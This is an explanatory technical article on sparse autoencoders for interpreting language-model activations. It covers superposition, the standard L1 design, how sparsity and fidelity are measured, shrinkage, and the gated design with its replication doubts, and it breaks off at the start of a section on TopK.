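# Standard, gated and other sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in language models

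## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how are its designs compared?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on language models in the hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs by how its parts work. Sparse autoencoders took their present form in 2023, and researchers have since proposed many variants. Most aim to rebuild the model's state more accurately from the same small number of directions.

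### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers can collect activations at several sites, including the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They can also collect them inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer whose hidden units are the model's neurons.

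Interpreting a language model's activations one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

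Sparse autoencoders grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored with very small networks. In this literature, a feature is a property the model itself represents, usually assumed to be a direction in activation space. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. This requires some of the directions to overlap, so a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. This interference is manageable because few features are active at once, as hardly any passage of text involves, for example, Hebrew, DNA and tax law together.

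*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), share a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 cases, and the readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout captures only half, however rare the features are. The higher accuracy therefore depends on the ReLU, which is also used in the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder.

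Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features stored at right angles, and so not in superposition, will each excite both neurons if their directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they tried to train models free of superposition. Even when they made activity so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. This persuaded them to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations afterwards.

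Researchers now dispute how often individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on how one defines "one job". In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model and its loss rose by only 2.9%, though they also found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's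 output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore involve a great many of them, even if each one is easy to interpret.

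This dispute casts more doubt on the original reason for using sparse autoencoders than on the method itself. The neuron results concern MLP units, but researchers also train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful whether or not the superposition theory is right.

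### The standard design

Two groups independently brought the method to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, treated polysemanticity as the obstacle and superposition as one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, building dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

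In "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic researchers tried stronger methods from the older field of dictionary learning but deliberately chose a weaker one, a simple autoencoder, because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that an iterative solver might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot read, whereas an autoencoder is built much like the model's own MLP layers.

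The design has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each latent, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The number of latents, the width, is usually many times the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all of these quantities to reduce a loss with two terms:

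loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without a penalty, an autoencoder this wide could reconstruct its input accurately while using a great many latents. Researchers want few latents to be active, but the number of active latents changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize the sum of the activations instead because it changes smoothly.

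A made-up case with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. Let the dictionary directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and let the encoder use the same three directions. Set b_dec to (1, 1) and every entry of b_enc to −0.5. Now encode x = (4, 1.4):

1. Subtracting b_dec leaves (3, 0.4).
2. The products with the three directions are 3, 0.4 and −2.12. Adding −0.5 to each gives 2.5, −0.1 and −2.62.
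3. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so f = (2.5, 0, 0). One latent is active.
4. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2.5 and adds b_dec back, which gives x̂ = (3.5, 1).

The squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.25, so the loss is 0.66. The sparse code drops the small second component and underestimates the first, giving 2.5 instead of 3. The L1 penalty pushes trained autoencoders towards this kind of underestimate, which is called shrinkage.

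The design also requires every column of W_dec to have length 1. Without this constraint, training could halve the first latent's activation to 1.25 and double its direction to (2, 0). The reconstruction and the active latent would stay the same, but the penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Repeating this rescaling could shrink the penalty towards zero without making the code any sparser.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

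L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. In the example above, one of three latents was active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of tests for comparing designs, reports that earlier researchers found the most interpretable latents in real dictionaries at an L0 of roughly 20 to 200.

Explained variance, one of two common measures of fidelity, compares the reconstructions directly with the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect copy scores 100% and an autoencoder that always returns the average activation scores 0%. A direction along which activations vary a lot counts heavily in this measure, even if the model makes little use of it.

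Loss recovered measures the effect on the model. Researchers run the model with the reconstructions in place of its real activations at one site and record its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They compare the result with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

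Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the zeros raise it to 8.0 and the reconstructions raise it to 3.2. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/5.0, or 96%. Karvonen and colleagues write the formula in a different but algebraically equivalent form. The percentage depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. At a site where they raise it only to 3.4, the same increase of 0.2 from the reconstructions would give 50%. The reconstructions can therefore do real harm to the model even when the percentage is high, and scores from different sites are not directly comparable.

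The choice of λ trades sparsity against fidelity. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a higher λ sets more latents to zero but loses information, while a lower λ improves the reconstruction but leaves more latents active. Each trained autoencoder is therefore one point on a chart of L0 against fidelity. If one design gives a sparser code and another a more faithful one, we can't tell from those two points which design is better.

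Researchers therefore train each design many times with different values of λ and join the best points into a curve, the sparsity-fidelity frontier. One design is better than another if its fidelity is higher at every L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared designs this way on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some of their curves were not smooth, which they attributed to the difficulty of training. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend using a range of sparsity levels in other kinds of tests, because many scores change with L0 whatever the design.

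### Latents, features and interpretability

A latent is one unit of a trained autoencoder, and a feature is a property the language model represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, although it takes evidence to show that a given latent matches a feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, use the word for any direction the autoencoder has learned, and note that these directions need not be interpretable.

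A latent can match a feature well but imperfectly. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that appears to detect Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. However, the latent was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent was active there instead. The number of latents is also not a count of the features. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active.

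Neither axis of the frontier measures whether a person can understand a latent. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of unlimited width and an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary could hold a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, and the decoder would return each activation exactly. This autoencoder would beat every real design on sparsity and fidelity, but it would be a lookup table. Knowing which latent was active would identify the activation without showing what it had in common with any other.

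Bricken and colleagues set further requirements for a decomposition. People should be able to interpret when each latent is active and how it affects later layers, and the two interpretations should be consistent. Together, the latents should also account for a substantial part of what the layer does. Fidelity is relevant only to this last requirement. They looked for a single metric that would track interpretability, but the one they tried, based on total information, did not generally agree with their own reading of the latents. They instead used a combination of manual inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. Two years later, Karvonen and colleagues called the sparsity-fidelity curve necessary but not sufficient.

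Most later designs tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. The gated design separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their size and applies the L1 penalty only to the choice. TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token. BatchTopK fixes that number only on average across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and directly penalises L0, the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient. Matryoshka training requires nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. End-to-end training replaces the squared error with the change that the reconstruction causes in the model's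 output. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output.

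## How does a gated sparse autoencoder differ from the standard one?

In the standard design, a single number determines both whether a latent is active and how much of its direction goes into the reconstruction. The L1 penalty acts on that number, so it cannot make the code sparse without also shrinking the values of active latents. To avoid this, the gated design gives the encoder separate parameters for the two jobs and penalises only the choice of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe this design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper.

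### Shrinkage and how to measure it

The fault already appears in an autoencoder with a single latent. Suppose that the activation is the number 1 whenever a certain feature is present and 0 otherwise, and that the latent's direction is also 1. Let a be the latent's activation when the feature is present. Ignoring the biases, the loss on such a token is

loss = (1 − a)² + λa

The slope of this loss is −2(1 − a) + λ, which is zero at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is therefore lowest at a = 0.5, where it is 0.75. Setting a = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly but give a loss of 1. Training therefore pushes a towards 0.5, which halves the reconstruction without making the code any sparser, since one latent is active either way.

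*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) extends this calculation to a feature of any strength g. The best activation is g − λ/2, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its size, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.5 or less disappears. How often the feature occurs doesn't affect this result, because tokens without the feature add nothing to the loss.

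Statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) describe the standard autoencoder as a fast approximation to the Lasso. A Lasso solver searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, whereas the encoder produces a code in a single pass.

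To measure shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey trained standard autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activations they were meant to copy.

Part of that shortfall may come from what the autoencoder misses rather than from the penalty. An autoencoder that misses some of the activation produces short reconstructions even if it estimates every active latent correctly. For example, if x is (3, 4) and the only active latent points along the first dimension, the best possible reconstruction is (3, 0), which is 60% as long as x. Making it longer would increase the error.

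Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a measure called the relative reconstruction bias, γ. It is the single number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make their average squared error as small as possible. It works out as

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

where x̂ · x is the dot product of the reconstruction and the original. A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. For the reconstruction (3, 0), γ is 9/9, or 1. If the penalty had lowered the reconstruction to (2.4, 0), γ would be 5.76/7.2, or 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 would restore the missing length.

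### Repairs that keep the standard encoder

The simplest fix is to correct the activations after training. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, then trained selected parts of the autoencoder further without the sparsity penalty. Statisticians sometimes use the Lasso in a similar way, selecting variables with it and then refitting them without a penalty.

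When Wright and Sharkey allowed any of the encoder's parameters to change, many more latents became active, because there was no longer a penalty to keep them inactive. Freezing the encoder kept exactly the same latents active as before. Learning only the scaling factors reduced the squared error by 6% on average. It also closed 16% of the perplexity gap between the original model and the model running on reconstructions (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

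These modest gains suggest that the sizes of the activations are only part of the problem. After the decoder was free to change, reconstructions in the first five layers were still only 92% to 98% as long as the originals. Wright and Sharkey suggest that the encoder may miss some features entirely. They also point to regression dilution, in which noise in an input lowers the best-fitting coefficient even without a penalty. Here the noise would come from other features whose directions overlap with the latent's, and changing the decoder cannot remove it.

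Their measurements only partly matched the one-latent calculation. Fine-tuning enlarged weak latents by a greater factor than strong ones, as the calculation predicts. But it also enlarged frequently active latents more than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between the scaling and the logarithm of frequency. The calculation does not include frequency, so it cannot fully explain what happens in a dictionary with thousands of interacting latents.

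Other researchers changed the penalty itself. One option is to replace the L1 penalty with a function that flattens out for large activations, so that shrinking a large activation barely reduces the penalty. Anthropic tried this with the tanh function in early 2024. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the change improved both sparsity and loss recovered, but that the team abandoned it because the latents were harder to interpret. The same update suggests that this judgment may have been too harsh for large, very sparse dictionaries.

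In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced a gradual version of this idea called p-annealing. It replaces the sum of the latent activations with the sum of each activation raised to a power p:

penalty = λ × (f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + …)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, each positive activation raised to the power p approaches 1, while each zero activation still contributes 0, so the sum approaches the number of active latents on that token.

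This reduces shrinkage because the penalty pulls large activations down less than small ones. For example, if two latents have activations of 4 and 0.5, they contribute 4 and 0.5 to the L1 penalty, which pulls both down equally. At p = 0.2, they contribute about 1.32 and 0.87, and the pull on the larger activation is only about a fifth of the pull on the smaller one. The penalty can therefore still push weak activations to zero, but it distorts strong ones much less.

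Starting with a low p works badly because the penalty is then no longer convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Karvonen and colleagues observed this in early experiments, so they kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. In the example above, the total falls from 4.5 to about 2.19 as p goes from 1 to 0.2, so the penalty would weaken by about half if λ stayed fixed. They therefore rescaled λ at every step so that each small change in p left the total penalty on recent batches unchanged.

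Karvonen and colleagues tested annealed autoencoders on language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. These autoencoders consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, and they reduced shrinkage about as much as gated ones did. On the chess model, gated autoencoders sometimes recovered more of the loss than annealed ones. But annealed autoencoders take less compute to train, because they need no additional parameters and no second pass through the decoder. Since annealing changes only the penalty, researchers can also combine it with the gated encoder, as Karvonen and colleagues did in a fourth set of autoencoders.

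More recently, Chaudhry and colleagues proposed keeping the L1 penalty but giving each latent its own penalty weight, based on its average activation during training. Latents with high averages get a small weight, which avoids most of the shrinkage, and latents with averages near zero get a large one. All weights start out equal, because otherwise a latent that happened to have low activations early in training would get the largest penalty and never recover.

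Chaudhry and colleagues also penalize the sum of the squared latent activations. This is meant to make the code more stable when many dictionary directions overlap, since a small change in the input can then switch the best L1 code to a different set of latents. The squared penalty also causes some shrinkage. Their loss halves the squared error, so in the one-latent case with no L1 penalty, the best latent activation is 1/(1 + 2λ₂) instead of 1, where λ₂ is the coefficient of the squared penalty. With λ₂ = 0.05, that is about 0.91. They report that this penalty slightly reduced explained variance in a synthetic test.

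The main benefit they claim is fewer dead latents, which never or almost never activate. In a synthetic test with heavily overlapping directions, over 95% of latents died in a TopK autoencoder at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% in theirs. But they trained every design without auxiliary methods for reviving dead latents, which TopK autoencoders normally depend on, so the test probably makes TopK look worse than it is in ordinary use.

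### The gated encoder

The gated design changes the encoder as well as the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the idea from gated linear units, network layers in which one set of outputs multiplies another. Their encoder has a gate path, which chooses the active latents, and a magnitude path, which estimates how active they are:

π(x) = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

f_gate(x) = 1 where π(x) > 0, and 0 elsewhere

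f_mag(x) = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f(x) = f_gate(x) × f_mag(x), latent by latent

A latent's activation is the output of its magnitude path if its gate is open, and zero otherwise. The decoder is the same as in the standard design.

With two full weight matrices, the encoder would be twice as large and the whole autoencoder about 50% larger. The design avoids this by tying the matrices together. Both paths read the activation along the same direction for a given latent, but the magnitude path can stretch or compress the reading:

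row i of W_mag = exp(r_mag,i) × row i of W_gate

Here r_mag contains one learned number per latent, and the exponential keeps the scaling factor positive. Compared with a standard autoencoder of the same width, the tied version adds only two numbers per latent, the scaling parameter and a second bias. For 131,072 latents and 1,000-dimensional activations, that means about 262,000 additional parameters, whereas an untied encoder would add about 131 million.

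### Training through a step function

Penalising f_gate directly would give no useful gradient for training this encoder. Each entry of f_gate is 0 or 1, so the sum of the entries is the number of open gates, which has the same problem as L0 in the standard design. The step function that produces each entry is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the gate.

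Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train on the values that π(x) has before the step, and use a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ ‖ReLU(π(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π(x)))‖²

The first loss term is the ordinary reconstruction error of the full autoencoder, with no penalty on the magnitudes. The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the positive part of π(x). Because π(x) changes smoothly, this penalty can push gates towards closing.

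On its own, the sparsity term would close every gate. The reconstruction error cannot counteract it directly, because no gradient passes back through the step function. The tied weights do receive a gradient from the reconstruction error through the magnitude path, but the gate's bias receives none. The auxiliary term at the end of the formula supplies the missing gradient. It measures the error when the decoder rebuilds x from the positive part of π(x) instead of the usual latent activations, so closing a gate that helps to rebuild x increases this error.

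In effect, the gate path trains like the encoder of a standard autoencoder, with a squared error and an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks its values too, but this does little harm because the finished autoencoder uses only their signs.

"Frozen" means that the auxiliary term treats the decoder's current weights as constants, so the term can change the gate path but not the decoder. Otherwise, the decoder would also learn to compensate for the gate path's shrunken values, which would reintroduce the bias through the dictionary. The decoder still learns from the ordinary reconstruction error throughout training.

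In the one-latent example with λ = 1 and a feature of strength 1, the gate path settles at 0.5, as the standard encoder did. This value is positive, so the gate is open. The magnitude path is trained only to reduce the squared error, so it settles at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. For a feature of strength 0.4, the penalty pushes the gate value down to zero, so the gate stays closed and the feature is lost, as in the standard design. Gating therefore corrects the size of active latents, but the L1 penalty still influences which features are strong enough to activate a latent.

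Each training step for a gated autoencoder takes about 50% more computation than a step for a standard one of equal width, because computing the loss requires two passes through the decoder. Total training time usually increases by much less, since much of it is spent running the language model to generate activations or reading stored ones from disk.

### The gate as a threshold

With tied weights, the two paths are equivalent to a single path with an unusual activation function. The derivation needs only one latent. Write w for its gate direction and ρ for exp(r_mag), and set b_dec to zero. The magnitude path computes

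z = ρ (w · x) + b_mag

and the gate is open when w · x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying this condition by ρ, which is positive, gives ρ (w · x) + ρ b_gate > 0. Since ρ (w · x) is equal to z − b_mag, the condition becomes

z > θ, where θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) b_gate

The latent's activation is therefore ReLU(z) when z is above θ and zero otherwise. Researchers call this function JumpReLU because, for a positive θ, the output jumps from zero to θ. If θ is zero or negative, the function is an ordinary ReLU.

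Suppose that exp(r_mag) is 1.5, b_gate is −1 and b_mag is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.2 + 1.5, or 1.7.

- For a projection w · x of 2, the gate value is 2 − 1 = 1, so the gate is open. The magnitude path gives z = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 3.2, which is above 1.7, and the latent's activation is 3.2.
- For a projection of 0.8, the gate value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the gate is closed. The magnitude path gives z = 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is below 1.7, and the activation is zero. An ordinary ReLU would have returned 1.4.

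This latent can never have an activation between 0 and 1.7.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy case to explain why such a jump might help. In it, the projection onto a latent's direction is noisy because other features overlap with that direction. The projection has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present.

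A ReLU outputs zero below an adjustable threshold and, above it, the distance from that threshold. A threshold of 0 gives accurate sizes, but the latent then activates in half the cases where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces these false activations to about 16% of such cases, but it also subtracts 1 from every projection above the threshold. Doubling the output gives the right value for a projection of 2, but turns 3 into 4 and 1.5 into 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs the full projection above it, so it returns 3 and 1.5 correctly.

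The toy case is unrealistic because it fixes the latent's direction and makes the feature present half the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they have not tested it and offer it only as an aid to intuition. The equivalence, however, is exact, and it connects the gated design to JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn the threshold directly.

### How much the reconstructions improve

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and standard autoencoders on three language models. In GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one that Bricken and colleagues had studied, they trained the autoencoders on the MLP neurons. In each of five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, they trained separate autoencoders on the output of the MLP block, the output of the attention block and the residual stream.

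"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares gated autoencoders with standard ones that have 50% more latents, because gated ones take more compute to train. At most sites, the gated dictionaries had 131,072 latents and the standard ones 196,608. This favours the standard design, since wider dictionaries generally reconstruct better. On GELU-1L, the gated design's advantage was larger when both dictionaries had the same width.

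The paper's main text reports that the gated design had the better sparsity-fidelity frontier at every site, but an appendix mentions one exception among the MLP and residual-stream sites of Gemma-7B. At many sites, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. The following pairs of runs from the paper have nearly equal fidelity.

| Model and site | Standard: L0 | Standard: loss recovered | Standard: γ | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: γ |
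|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 | 12.3 | 97.1% | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 20 | 56.8 | 87.2% | 0.89 | 24.4 | 87.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 97.3 | 92.5% | 0.88 | 55.2 | 92.7% | 0.99 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 79.8 | 78.4% | 0.92 | 38.3 | 78.4% | 0.99 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 28 | 91.9 | 73.3% | 0.82 | 27.8 | 73.4% | 0.99 |
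| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 4 | 20.0 | 86.4% | 0.95 | 15.8 | 87.1% | 1.01 |

The reduction in active latents ranges from about a fifth in the last row to more than two thirds in the row above it. Gating also largely removes shrinkage (see the γ columns). In the standard autoencoders, shrinkage generally worsens as λ rises and the code becomes sparser. For the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, for example, γ falls from about 0.90 at an L0 of 330 to 0.72 at an L0 of 11, whereas the gated runs at that site stay between 0.99 and 1.04.

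Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret because the standard autoencoders trained badly. In the residual stream of Gemma-7B's layer 27, the standard autoencoders recovered 39% to 62% of the loss, with only 1% to 3% of their latents alive. Gated autoencoders recovered 82% to 90%, with about 30% of their latents alive. A gap this large may reflect failed training runs as much as the choice of encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that latent death was unpredictable. In a few runs with many dead latents, γ was also well above 1, so γ is a reliable sign of shrinkage only when training has gone reasonably well.

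The attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B is uninformative for a different reason. Loss recovered exceeded 100% there, even for standard autoencoders with almost no active latents. The researchers used text that differed from Gemma's own training data, and on this text, replacing the site's output with its average improved the model's predictions.

The training settings were not identical either. On the two larger models, the standard autoencoders used higher learning rates and a rescaled squared error. The researchers searched for the standard design's best learning rate only on GELU-1L, where the gated design was also ahead. This result, together with those from sites where most latents survived in both designs, makes it unlikely that poor training explains the whole difference.

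### Where the gain comes from

Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed or altered parts of the method one at a time on GELU-1L:

- **Letting the auxiliary term change the decoder:** Fidelity fell at a given L0. This supports the idea that the L1 penalty should affect as few parameters as possible.
- **Removing r_mag:** Fidelity fell slightly. The two paths could then differ only in their biases.
- **Untying the two weight matrices:** Fidelity also fell slightly, even though the encoder had far more parameters. Tying the weights therefore seems to cost nothing.

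Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that every key part was necessary for strong performance. This seems too strong for r_mag, since removing it made only a small difference. The frozen decoder has a clearer theoretical purpose, but later experience with it was mixed.

They also tested whether correcting shrinkage alone could explain the improvement. They took a trained standard autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This control, called "rescale and shift", has an encoder of the same form as a gated one, so it can estimate magnitudes just as flexibly, but it can only use the directions the standard method learned.

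The control removed the shrinkage and improved fidelity a little, but most of the gap to the gated autoencoder remained, even with dictionaries of equal width. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions, which gated training can find because the L1 penalty interferes with them less. This fits Wright and Sharkey's earlier finding that rescaling latents recovered only 16% of the perplexity gap. The control covers only one small model, and it doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

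Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary. They replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches step by step for a good sparse combination of dictionary directions for each activation. Any remaining difference between designs must come from their dictionaries. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. The gated encoder came much closer to the search's results than the standard encoder did, so much of the benefit appears to come from the encoder.

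In the same experiment, the best standard dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99. Even for a code with only 10 active latents, it worked better than a dictionary from an autoencoder trained to be that sparse. A strong L1 penalty may therefore damage the dictionary's directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the result could be an artefact, because standard autoencoders have many very weak activations that raise L0 without contributing much.

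### Replication and remaining doubts

A team at Anthropic soon tried to reproduce the improvement and found that gated autoencoders had a much lower squared error than standard ones at a given L0. TopK autoencoders performed about as well as gated ones. But to make the gated design work, the team had to let the auxiliary term train the decoder. When they froze the decoder in that term, as the original method requires, its columns kept shrinking during training and r_mag kept growing.

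A difference in set-up probably explains why this appears to contradict the ablation, in which unfreezing the decoder made results worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the length of every decoder column at 1, whereas the Anthropic team let the lengths vary. Without a fixed length, training can shrink a column and enlarge the matching magnitude without changing the reconstruction, as in the standard design. The drift the Anthropic team saw follows this pattern. Neither group tested both set-ups side by side, so the advice to freeze the decoder is safest for dictionaries whose columns have a fixed length.

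Comparing the designs by L0 may also be unfair, because a gated autoencoder's threshold removes the weak activations that raise a standard autoencoder's L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning weak activations from a standard autoencoder after training might be an easy way to narrow the gap. They did not test this, and their "rescale and shift" control does not show whether it would work, because it was meant to correct the sizes of activations. Part of the twofold reduction in active latents may therefore be possible without a new architecture.

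The jump in the activation function makes the encoder more flexible, but language models contain no step functions, so the encoder might fit patterns in the activations that the model itself does not use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of this on held-out text. In a small blinded study, human raters also found gated and standard latents similarly interpretable. But the researchers acknowledge that these checks do not test whether the latents play a causal role in the model's computation.

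The jump also complicates some methods for tracing that role. Integrated gradients, for example, estimates how much an input contributes to an output by adding up gradients at a series of points between a baseline and the actual input. When a latent switches on between two of those points, its activation jumps from zero to the threshold, but the gradients on either side do not reflect this jump. The method can then misjudge the latent's contribution.

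## How do TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU choose the active latents?

A gated autoencoder with tied weights in effect gives each latent a threshold, but it still relies on an L1 penalty to set it. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders do not use an L1 penalty. They keep the standard linear encoder and decoder but change how the encoder's raw outputs, or pre-activations, become latent activations.

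Suppose a dictionary has four latents, and the encoder produces the pre-activations in the top row of this table for two tokens, A and B. The other rows show what each rule passes to the decoder.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 | |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 4 and 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
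| BatchTopK, budget of 4 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 1 |

In this example, TopK keeps the two largest values for each token. BatchTopK also keeps four values in total, but it picks the four largest across both tokens, so one token can have more active latents than the other. JumpReLU keeps every value above its latent's threshold, which is 0.5 for all four latents here.

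### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied TopK to language models at OpenAI. They adapted it from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013. The encoder and the loss are

f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

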